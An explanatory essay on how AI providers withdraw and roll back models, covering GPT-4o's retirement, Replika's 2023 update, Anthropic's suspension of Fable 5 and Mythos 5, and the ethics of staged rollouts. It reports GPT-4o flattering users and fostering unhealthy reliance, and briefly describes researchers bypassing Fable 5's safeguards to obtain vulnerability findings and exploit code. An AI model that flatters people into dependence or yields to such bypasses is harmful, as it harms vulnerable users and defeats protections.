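GPT-4o came out in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. During the launch broadcast, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Protests began within hours of GPT-4o's withdrawal. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Lai writes that GPT-4o returned within days as an optional older model.

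GPT-4o returned only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI later explained that some Plus and Pro users had asked for more time to move their work, such as brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Free users may have missed the model just as much, but they had to subscribe to get it back.

Some people with paid accounts had trouble too. One person in Lai's collection of posts wrote, "I am stuck on a teams account and have no access to 4o." A Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) was relieved that older models were available again but complained that the option was "buried in settings".

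Subscribers who chose GPT-4o didn't always get its answers, either. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-conversation. This was a safety measure, but it affected the emotional conversations that many people had wanted GPT-4o back for.

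### When each group lost GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice of the model's final retirement from ChatGPT. The last day of access depended on how a person used the model.

| Users | End of access to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT users | August 7, 2025 |
| Plus and Pro subscribers | February 13, 2026 |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu customers | February 13, 2026, in ordinary chats; April 3, 2026, in custom GPTs |
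| API customers using the alias for ChatGPT's version | February 17, 2026 |
| API customers pinned to the May 2024 version | October 23, 2026 |
| API customers pinned to the August or November 2024 version | January 14, 2027 |

GPT-4o is still available through the API, as the last row shows, but only in versions older than the one ChatGPT users last had. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT through 2025 and offered that version to programmers only through the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest". In March 2025 it said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated version, which customers could have pinned, but Wu found in August 2026 that it had never done so. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI gave customers about three months' notice before shutting down the alias, which it did four days after the model left ChatGPT. After that, the newest GPT-4o available through the API was from November 2024.

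Organizations with custom GPTs got seven extra weeks to adapt them. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that custom GPTs built on a retired model move automatically to the closest newer one. They keep working, but detailed instructions written for GPT-4o may produce different results on the new model, and colleagues who use the tool may not know why.

Companies that fine-tuned GPT-4o on their own data face a harder deadline, because their models shut down with the version they were built on. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning platform to new training jobs on January 6, 2027, eight days before the last GPT-4o versions shut down. A company that has not trained a replacement by January 6 will have to do without one or train it elsewhere.

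OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because newer models had taken on the qualities people liked and only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. It didn't say whether that percentage was of all users or only of those who could choose the model. If it was of all users, and only the one in twenty who paid could choose GPT-4o, then 2% of those with the choice were using it. OpenAI credited GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with the improvements in personality, but it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after GPT-4o.

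Some users are still campaigning to save GPT-4o eight months after its withdrawal. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes an October 2026 proposal that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models, without their training data or training methods. OpenAI would then not have to keep running the models, but it could no longer correct or withdraw them, which matters if a model itself was part of the problem.

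### Replika's change in February 2023

The most thorough study of users who lost a model's familiar behavior concerns Replika, an AI companion app. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. In response, Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide, including for adults. Companions that had flirted with their users the day before now answered, "let's change the subject".

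For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Reddit's Replika forums from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Because the total number of posts also grew, the negative share rose less sharply, from about a quarter to 38%. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

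The researchers also used software to search for phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I want to die". These appeared in 4 posts before the change and 63 after, or 0.13% and 0.65% of all posts. The forum's moderators were concerned enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines. But the change may have brought people in distress to the forum, so distress among Replika's users didn't necessarily rise fivefold. The researchers found no rise in negativity in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update.

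Two surveys help explain the strength of the reaction. In one, 101 users rated their relationship with their Replika as closer than that with a close friend, but less close than that with a family member. In the other, 120 users rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn various losses. The average was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. The researchers recruited both groups from Replika communities, the second with help from the company's chief executive, so casual users and people who had already quit in anger were unlikely to take part.

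On March 24, seven weeks after the change, Replika let users who had signed up before February 1 restore their old companions. This rule matched the group that had lost the old behavior more closely than OpenAI's rule, which gave GPT-4o back to paying users. Both companies made the old version optional rather than switching everyone back.

The forum data end in February, so they can't show whether the restoration helped. De Freitas and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined that an update had made their companion cold and distant. Some also read that they could return to the old version.

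| Imagined update | Mourning without the option to return | Mourning with the option |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |

The option to go back reduced mourning but left it far above the level for people whose companion had not changed. In the second row, where nothing had changed, the offer to go back nearly doubled the score, perhaps because people began to suspect a hidden change. A provider that offers a rollback may therefore alarm some users who had noticed no problem.

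In a further experiment with 302 users, even an imagined improvement caused some sense of loss. People who imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language scored 21 for mourning, compared with 14 for those who imagined no change. The score was 40 for those who imagined that the improved companion could also be in love with 600 other people at once. Participants were reacting to a few sentences about an imaginary update, so the comparisons between groups are more informative than the scores.

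### What GPT-4o's users said

Research on GPT-4o's removal consists mostly of analyses of public posts, usually ones that carried the protesters' own hashtag, #keep4o.

| Study | Posts | Period | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150, in Japanese and English | August 8–9, 2025 | Attachment in 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones |
| Lai | 1,482 in English, from 381 accounts | August 6–14, 2025 | Attachment in 27% of posts, reliance for work in 13% |
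| Wu | 61,846 in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts | August 2025 to March 2026 | Trust or relationship cited in 37% of posts that gave a reason |

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), the smallest of these studies, suggests that people in Japan think of themselves more in terms of their relationships, which would explain the gap between the languages. The data can't test that explanation. Japanese and English speakers may have used GPT-4o for different purposes, and nearly a third of the English posts were memes and other items that fit no category. The study also used GPT-5, the model people were complaining about, as its second coder.

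Many people had practical reasons to object. Lai quotes someone who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. About 6% of the posts Lai studied expressed both attachment and reliance for work. In Wu's much larger collection, 28% of the posts that gave a reason said that no replacement was good enough. These findings suggest that the protest was not only grief, whereas *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes it as a reaction driven by attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss".

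The way OpenAI removed the model probably made people angrier. In Lai's collection, 31 posts used words such as "forced" or "imposed", and 16 of them (52%) also appealed to users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. This sample is very small, and calling a change "forced" is already close to a complaint about rights. Still, Wu's later data show a similar concern. Among posts that made a demand, 46% included a call for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% that included a call for access to GPT-4o. Only 1% included a request for compensation or a similar remedy.

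Lai and Naito both recommend gentler transitions, and Naito suggests a short period in which everyone can use both models. This is sensible, but the second removal shows that notice has limits. OpenAI gave two weeks' warning in 2026, and posts then peaked for the eight months covered by Wu's data. By then the campaign was well organized and the loss looked permanent, so the peak doesn't prove that the warning was useless.

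One man interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had spent months developing a romantic companion in ChatGPT and said that GPT-4o's removal had "lobotomized" her. Other users wrote custom instructions to preserve a companion's personality, according to *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community. The study quotes one user who credited such methods with a successful move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

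A reversal that may not last can cause its own difficulties. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied posts from five Reddit communities devoted to relationships with AI. In a random sample of 500 posts, 50 discussed the end or disruption of such a relationship. People who believed the change could be undone tended to get stuck trying repeatedly to fix their companion, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. GPT-4o's return in August 2025 gave subscribers six more months with the model, but if the same pattern holds for them, it also gave them a reason to expect that protest would work again.

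None of these studies can show how many users the removal harmed. The accounts in Wu's collection averaged nearly ten posts each, so a committed minority wrote much of the material. For scale, 0.1% of a service with 500 million users is 500,000 people, about eighty times the number of accounts Wu found. People who switched to GPT-5 and forgot about GPT-4o had no reason to use the hashtag, and neither did people whom GPT-4o had harmed or who were better off without it. Wu also used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts, and has so far compared only its labels for users' stated reasons with a human reader's, on 200 posts, finding moderate agreement.

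A clinician interviewed by Fortune (2026) expected that people in good mental health might be fine without GPT-4o, but that some who were strongly attached could grieve as they would for a friend. This is plausible given the evidence, which shows that some people suffered but gives little indication of how many.

### The case for withdrawing GPT-4o

OpenAI had good reasons to want people off GPT-4o. The model still flattered its users after the April 2025 rollback, and families had sued over deaths they blamed on ChatGPT. In August 2025 the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A member of its technical staff later called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in a since-deleted post.

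On this view, the grief is a symptom of the problem. A chatbot that agrees with everything and is always available can become the main support of someone who would be better off with human help, and that person will defend it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, OpenAI can learn little from thousands of posts in GPT-4o's favor about whether the model was good for the people who wrote them.

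The opposing view is that adults can judge what helps them. Fortune's clinician said that socially isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practicing conversation with a friendly chatbot. Several people in Lai's collection said that GPT-4o had helped them through depression or anxiety. Sudden removal is a risk for such users even if their attachment was unhealthy, just as stopping a drug abruptly can be dangerous for someone who should never have started it.

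Each view could be right about some people, but posts can't show how many fit each description. A provider could find out more by withdrawing the model from randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart and asking everyone about their mood, sleep and contact with other people.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, it cited low use and the wish to concentrate on the models most people use, rather than the safety argument. It also left the model available through the API, where any developer could build a companion app on it. OpenAI presumably wouldn't have done that if it considered GPT-4o too dangerous to offer at all, but it may have judged the model unsuitable for a mass-market app while trusting business customers to add their own safeguards.

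### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models for reasons unrelated to how much users liked them. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. The same day, it had released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for selected organizations that defend computer systems.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The order came amid a wider dispute between the company and the Trump administration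 over military and intelligence uses of its technology, the German broadcaster DW reported.

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Like Replika, Anthropic applied a restriction to all its users because it couldn't separate out the people it was meant for. According to exchange4media's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 globally after US security order* (2026), Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could go back to the ones they had used the week before.

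The models returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who regained access |
|---|---|
| From June 26 | A set of US organizations, to Mythos 5, after government approval |
| July 1 | Users worldwide, to Fable 5 on Anthropic's own products |
| After July 1, no date given | Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, to Fable 5 |

Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first because Anthropic had a short list of known customers and the government could approve some of them individually. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait, as did some American ones. The government could not approve the general public person by person, and they waited 19 days for Fable 5. Companies that buy Claude through a cloud service waited longer, although many of them had avoided the worst effects of Anthropic's misrouting fault in August 2025.

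Fable 5 was more restrictive when it returned than before Anthropic suspended it. The company had trained a new safety classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier stops that technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it does, the software tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

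Anthropic hasn't published how often this happens, but even a low rate can affect many requests. Suppose one coding request in 100,000 uses the forbidden technique, and the new classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 200 that the old one would have let through. Out of a million coding requests, the new classifier would stop about ten misuses and send about 5,000 harmless requests to the older model. Programmers would be affected most, and someone who only drafts letters with Fable 5 might never notice.

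Whether the trade was worthwhile depends on how dangerous the technique was. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. By its own account, the new classifier blocks something people could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down a flaw that had led to the withdrawal of its newest product, but government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong, which supports the company's view. However dangerous the technique was, customers might have waited longer to get Fable 5 back without the new classifier.

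### Why a late reversal costs more

A rollback helps people whom the new version harmed and hurts people who have adapted to it. Those harmed need relief as soon as the update arrives. Few people have adapted by then, but the number grows as users learn what the new version does well, rewrite their instructions and build tools around it. Wu makes the same point about retiring models, arguing that a model becomes more valuable to its users as they use it.

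Suppose a million people receive an update that fails at something 20,000 of them need, and each of those 20,000 loses an hour a week as a result. Each week, another 10,000 people build something that works only with the new version and would take four hours to replace.

| Time of rollback | People who have adapted | Hours they lose in the rollback | Time until the hours saved exceed the hours lost |
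|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 week | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2 weeks |
| After 4 weeks | 40,000 | 160,000 | 8 weeks |
| After 20 weeks | 200,000 | 800,000 | 40 weeks |

If engineers could repair the new version in a month, a rollback after one week would still be worthwhile, but a rollback after four weeks would take more of users' time than it saved. The case for a rollback probably weakens even faster than this, because some of the users the update harmed will have found another way to do the task or left the service. Adaptation eventually slows, since most people who build something around a model do so in the first months.

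Fable 5 and GPT-4o are near the two ends of this scale. Fable 5's users had it for three days before the suspension, and most of their working methods still suited an older Claude model. Subscribers who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 had been able to use it for 21 months, with one short break. If Marta had used it all that time, she might have learned that it reads her staff schedule correctly only when she asks about one day at a time. That knowledge would be of little use with a new model, and she would have to find what works by trial and error.

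The calculation only makes sense when both sides lose the same kind of thing. Hours spent rewriting instructions can't outweigh a suicide, so a model that endangers lives should be withdrawn however many people have adapted to it. But delay makes withdrawing it harder too. Naito argues that once many people are attached to a model, even a safety change looks to them like the loss of a companion, and the company faces a backlash. OpenAI's experience fits this account, since the company didn't retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good until six months after its first attempt.

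Letting users choose between the old and new versions for a while avoids much of the harm from an ordinary fault, because users hurt by the update can go back while those who have adapted to it keep it. The choice protects users less well when the fault is that the model flatters them, because those most at risk may prefer the flattering version.

Both the release and the rollback can harm members of a canary group. They encounter the fault first, and if the provider takes weeks to recognize it, some of them will have come to depend on other parts of the update by the time the provider withdraws it. Users outside the group never had the new version, so they lose nothing in the rollback.

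## Whether the risk is shared fairly: consent, compensation and law

Users in canary groups take on risks mainly for the benefit of other users. Medical researchers have long faced a similar imbalance. *The Belmont Report*, a statement of research ethics written by a US national commission in 1979, gives the example of poor patients in hospital wards in the 19th and early 20th centuries, who bore most of the burdens of research while private patients got most of the improved care.

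### Four tests of a fair rollout

The Belmont Report set out principles for medical and behavioral research, but they also suggest four tests for any scheme that gives some users an update before others.

The users who get a change to the model first should have agreed to go first. The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, so a clause in terms of service that hardly anyone reads is weak consent.

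They should also share in the benefit. Belmont objects to research that burdens people who are unlikely to gain from its results.

Users who are exposed to the risk of a staged update or reversal should be able to bear the harm if something goes wrong. The Belmont Report asks researchers to select subjects in an order of preference, such as adults before children, and to avoid adding to the burdens of people who already carry heavy ones.

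Finally, exposing a group to an update first should help to find faults in it. The Belmont Report warns against choosing research subjects for "their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability" rather than for reasons related to the problem under study. It also limits risks to those the research needs. If a group's use of a chatbot can't reveal a fault, sending that group the update first puts its members at risk without helping to find the fault.

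### How an update differs from research

The Belmont Report defines research as activity that tests a hypothesis and adds to general knowledge, and practice as activity that aims solely to help a particular patient and has a reasonable chance of success. A product update fits neither definition well, because the provider hopes to help users in general, and itself, and studies the results mainly to decide what to do with its product. The report also expressly leaves out policy for social experiments, on the grounds that they might raise different problems.

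US law does not regulate most company tests. The Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects, typically doesn't cover them because companies don't design them to add to general knowledge, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *informed consent in social media research* (2014). Google once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that got the most clicks on ads, and none of them counted as research. The distinction gives companies an odd incentive to keep their results private, since publishing them invites more criticism. Schroeder (2016) would remove the distinction and apply the same core standards to every organization that experiments on people: some outside oversight, a specific and legitimate stated purpose, and as much informed consent as possible.

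A patient can usually refuse to join a trial and still get the standard treatment, whereas a chatbot user often can't refuse an update. But the risk to each user is usually far smaller than the risk to a trial patient. In the earlier example of a fault that harms 1 user in 100,000 a week, a member of the canary group had a 1 in 44,000 chance of harm. Requiring signed consent for that would be excessive, but a provider could still choose the group fairly and tell its members what happened.

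### Six ways to choose who goes first

The table applies the four tests to six policies.

| Who goes first | Did they agree? | Do they share the benefit? | Can they bear the harm? | Does it help find the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly, though refusing an employer can be hard | Yes | Usually; they know the model is a candidate and can reach its engineers | Partly; they work differently from customers and may run other software |
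| Volunteers | Yes, if the provider explains the risks | Yes, through early access | Usually; they can avoid relying on the new version | Partly; they report more but aren't typical |
| Random users | No, unless asked | Yes, especially if the group changes each time | Some can't | Yes; they resemble everyone else, though few report problems |
| Free users | No, unless asked | Only if they get the improved model afterward | Often poorly; they may have no older version to return to | Mainly for faults that affect free users |
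| Paying users | Partly, if they bought the plan for early access | Yes | Often; many can switch models, but their work may depend on the product | Mainly for faults that affect heavy users |
| Everyone at once | No | Yes | Some can't | Yes, and fastest, but far more people are at risk |

Releasing an update to everyone at once looks the fairest in one sense, because each person bears an equal share of the risk. The Belmont Report lists equal shares as one accepted way to distribute burdens, alongside need, effort, contribution to society and merit. But the total harm is much larger. In the earlier example, full release harmed about 13 times as many people as holding the update at 1% of users until a signal appeared.

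Sending updates to free users first most resembles 19th-century hospital wards if subscribers then get the repaired model and free users don't. A company could reply that free users pay nothing and that testing is their contribution. That would be a reasonable bargain if the company offered it openly, but users can't agree to testing they don't know about. Free users have more choice than ward patients did, since many can switch to another free chatbot. In 2026, OpenAI mostly did the reverse with new models, releasing them to subscribers first.

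Paying users can come close to giving real consent. Someone who buys a Pro plan to get new models early has accepted some of the risk, provided the company says that early models may have more faults, but someone who buys it for the higher usage limits has not. An organization's administrator can accept early access on behalf of employees who never hear about it.

### Volunteers agree, but random users are representative

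The hardest conflict in the table is between consent and detection. Random users are better for detecting problems because, unlike volunteers, they resemble the people who will get the update later, but nobody has asked them to accept the risk.

One compromise is to invite people at random. Suppose a provider with 500 million users invites 5 million of them to join a test and 10% accept, giving it about 500,000 members. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, about 7,500 of them would be invited, and if they accepted only half as often, about 375 would join.

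If the provider could identify these users, it could correct the averages by counting each of the 375 twice. But 375 people would still be too few to detect a doubling of their complaints from 1% to 2%, which takes about 2,300 people on each version. The original 7,500 would have been enough. Asking for consent can therefore remove the people whose experience the provider most needs to understand, even when the provider does everything else right.

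Inviting users to volunteer works better for faults that are common or affect all kinds of users alike. It is also a good way to learn about a change in tone, because volunteers can answer detailed questions about it. For rare harms to small groups, a provider must either test on people who haven't agreed or release the update with less evidence, in which case those people get it anyway.

### The Facebook emotion study

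A Facebook experiment shaped much of the modern debate about testing on users. During a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, the main page where people see their friends' posts, for 689,003 users. It omitted positive posts for some users and negative posts for others. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted, depending on the user. For control groups, it omitted a comparable share of posts at random.

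People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly gloomier posts. The share of positive words in their posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. People who saw fewer negative posts showed the opposite effects, which were about as small. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the largest effect was one fewer positive word for every five people.

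The study still caused an outcry when it appeared in 2014. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, part of a textbook on social research, describes two main complaints. Participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms, and no outside body had given the study a meaningful ethical review. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its rules didn't apply because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

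The tiny average effect is only partly reassuring, because a few people who were already depressed could still have had a much worse week, and nobody knew who they were.

### Do people object to experiments or to what is in them?

One explanation for the outcry is that people dislike experiments as such. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant judged one of three decisions: to give everyone policy A, to give everyone policy B, or to assign people at random to A or B and compare the results.

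In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety precautions, either on their ID badges or on posters in the treatment rooms. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93 on average and the posters 4.35, but rated an experiment comparing the two 2.74. Health care workers showed the same pattern.

In the four experiments whose comments the researchers analyzed, 18% of people who judged a random test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who judged a policy applied to everyone made that complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either. Similarly, releasing a chatbot update to all users without consent exposes more people than an A/B test without consent, but it attracts less criticism as an experiment on users.

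Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn replied in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019) that the pattern could arise even if nobody disliked experiments. If 30% of guests can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each a problem for 30% of guests. Handing out the two at random is a problem for 60%, because any of them might get the dessert they can't eat.

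The original data fit this account quite well. In a scenario about retirement plans, 19.4% of participants objected to one policy, 19.4% to the other and 36.8% to the experiment, which is just under the sum of the first two figures. In a scenario about genetic testing, 15.5% objected to one policy, 8.8% to the other and 21.2% to the experiment.

Because each participant had rated only one option, Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how the same person would rate both policies. They asked 99 new people to rate both, used the correlation between the two ratings to pair up the original participants, and took the lower rating from each pair. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less acceptable policies. Dietvorst and colleagues did not reanalyze the other two scenarios, including the hospital one, but criticized their design.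 They argued that the hospital director who runs the test seems to withhold a lifesaving reminder from some patients for no good reason.

The same three researchers had run six studies on corporate experiments for *Critical Condition*. When participants accepted every policy in an experiment, they accepted the experiment too, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes or a lack of consent. When they found a policy unacceptable, they also objected to the experiment, but less strongly than to the policy alone. In *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, an interview published by the Spanish business school Esade, Uri Simonsohn gives the example of an employer who wants staff to go to the gym. People don't mind a test that pays some employees €5 a visit, but they hate one that fines employees who don't go, because they hate the fine.

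Meyer's group then had each participant judge both policies and the experiment. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) used five scenarios and 1,955 people. In four of the scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. For retirement plans, the experiment averaged 3.36 and the less-liked policy 3.77. The exception was the design of self-driving cars, where the experiment averaged 3.62 and the less-liked policy 3.31. Overall, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy.

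This is good evidence that some people object to experiments themselves, but it doesn't show that the public opposes testing, because 37% of participants ranked the experiment best of the three options and 44% ranked it worst. The effect also seems to depend on how researchers describe the choice. A team led by Nina Mazar reproduced it with the original wording but not in six altered versions, and concluded that it doesn't generalize. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the altered versions changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered.

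None of the scenarios described here involved a chatbot. The two camps agree that people object to a test if it includes something they would dislike getting on its own. That would probably cover the July 2026 cut in reasoning effort, which gave subscribers less of what they were paying for. Simonsohn advises companies to ask users beforehand whether each version is acceptable, and to be open about testing. Such a survey is useful for a change people can see and understand, such as shorter answers, but it can't help with a hidden fault, because nobody knows about the fault before the test.

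Surveys of attitudes also can't settle whether a practice is fair. People may accept an unfair arrangement because someone else bears the burden. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* offers a hint of this. It asked almost 2,000 people about medical trials that assign patients at random before anyone tells them about the study. About 75% would recommend that an ethics board approve such a trial, but only 60% would be comfortable as a patient in one.

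### The companies' best case

Companies can argue that users would choose staged testing if they decided before knowing who would go first. In the earlier example, a fault harms 1 user in 100,000 a week. If the provider draws a new 1% group at random for each update, each user's risk from such an update, before the draw, is about 1 in 4.4 million, compared with about 1 in 330,000 if everyone got it together. Staging makes every user about 13 times safer, so nobody has a selfish reason to refuse it.

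That argument is persuasive only if the draw is random. If the same users always went first, they would be safer without staging, so they would need another reason to agree, such as early access to better models.

Testing can also prevent well-intentioned mistakes. Meyer and colleagues describe how the publisher Pearson drew criticism for adding encouraging messages to its teaching software at some schools but not others. The students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. Without the test, the company might well have given the messages to everyone, and probably nobody would have complained.

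The companies also argue that asking permission for every change would slow repairs. Suppose a provider with 500 million users finds the same fault and has to ask each person before fixing it. If half haven't answered after a week, the fault will harm about 2,500 of those people in the following week. Many users of the flattering version of GPT-4o might have refused the rollback, including some of the people that version was harming most.

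This is a good reason not to require consent for repairs, but it doesn't apply to every experiment. A test meant to cut the company's computing costs doesn't fix anything for the users in it, and they may get worse answers with no benefit in return. The need for speed also doesn't explain why a company would stay silent after the repair is finished.

### Notice, opt-outs and protection for vulnerable users

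The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold some information from subjects if full disclosure would invalidate the study, but not if it would merely inconvenience the researcher. The withholding must be necessary, the undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal, and there must be a suitable plan to tell subjects afterward. Researchers must also answer direct questions truthfully.

A chatbot provider could follow these rules fairly easily. It could tell users of both versions that a test is under way but wait until the test ends to say which version each user had, since people may rate the new version differently if they know they have it. A user who asks whether their account is in a test should get an honest reply. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI could probably have announced that some requests were running at lower reasoning effort and still have measured usage.

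Warning users after a fault matters more than warning them beforehand, because the provider then knows what to warn them about. After the GPT-4o rollback, Georgetown Law asked whether people learned that their conversations could raise concerns about mental health, emotional reliance or risky behavior. A general blog post reaches people who follow AI news, while a message in the affected conversation would reach someone who had acted on the model's advice. The provider could send that message without reading the conversation if its logs record which version answered.

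An opt-out from early updates would give individuals a choice that administrators of large organizations already have for some features. It would add little to other users' risk. If 20% of users opted out, everyone else's chance of being in a test group of 1% of all users would rise from 1% to 1.25%. The loss of information could be more serious, because an opt-out protects people only from faults that other people's use can reveal. If people who ask about their health or legal problems are especially likely to opt out, testers will miss faults in those answers, and the same people will encounter those faults at full release.

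Redrawing the test group for each update would stop the same people from bearing the risk every time, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but it would not protect someone for whom being in the group even once is too risky.

Belmont's order of preference suggests leaving vulnerable people out of the first stage. But if a provider leaves them out of every stage, it first tests the new version on them at full release, when far more of them are exposed. The provider could reduce this problem by protecting conversations instead of labeling people. During the first stage, software could send any conversation that shows signs of a crisis to the old version, much as ChatGPT already sends some sensitive conversations to a different model. Staff could test the new version offline on difficult conversations. If the results were good, the provider could let the new version handle a small number of real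 ones at a later stage, with separate monitoring and a lower threshold for stopping.

This would work only as well as the software that detects a crisis. It would also require the provider to scan conversations for signs of mental illness, which some users would find more intrusive than the test itself.

### Compensation

Staging prevents enough harm that the users it protects could, in principle, compensate the users it exposes. Suppose each person harmed by the fault in the earlier example loses $1,000. Holding the update at 1% reduces the number of people harmed from 1,529 to 114, which saves about $1.4 million. The extra risk to the 5 million people in the canary group is worth about 2 cents each, or $100,000 in total.

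Paying everyone in the group 2 cents would be pointless, however, because 114 of them would still be out $1,000. Paying those 114 in full would cost only $114,000, but they are hard to find. If the company recognizes 1 case in 100, as in the earlier example, it knows of about one of them.

Companies tend to offer compensation that is easy to give to everyone. After the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, Anthropic reset usage limits, which suited the one fault that seems to have used up allowances too fast. But a reset returns only what a subscriber has used since the last renewal. Someone who had used 90% of an allowance would get that 90% back, while someone whose allowance had renewed that morning would get almost nothing, even if the second person had lost far more work.

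A credit based on the number of faulty answers would be fairer, and a provider with good logs could calculate it. But it still wouldn't cover harm outside the product. If Marta's chatbot overlooks Tom's short night, a credit of ten extra messages would be of little use to her and wouldn't compensate Tom at all.

Users may care less about compensation than about other remedies. GPT-4o's defenders rarely asked for compensation and far more often wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. But they had lost a model they liked, and people whose finances or health were harmed by a faulty answer might have different priorities.

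### What EU law requires

The European Union has a law that deals directly with changes to digital services. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) applies when a business supplies a consumer with such a service over a period of time. It covers changes beyond those needed to keep the service in line with the contract and with what consumers can reasonably expect, a standard the directive calls conformity. Each such change must meet these conditions:

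- The contract allows it and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The business informs the consumer of it clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way, the business must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later.

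Consumers do not have this right to leave if the business lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and the old version still conforms. In effect, the law encourages companies to offer ordinary users something like pinning.

Article 19 largely resolves the concern about slow repairs. A rollback that fixes a fault making the service worse than the contract promises maintains conformity, so it needn't meet these conditions. Replacing a popular model with a different one is much more likely to count as a change under the article. Many cases in between are uncertain, and *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), a legal analysis of the directive, treats even the meaning of "modification" as an open question.

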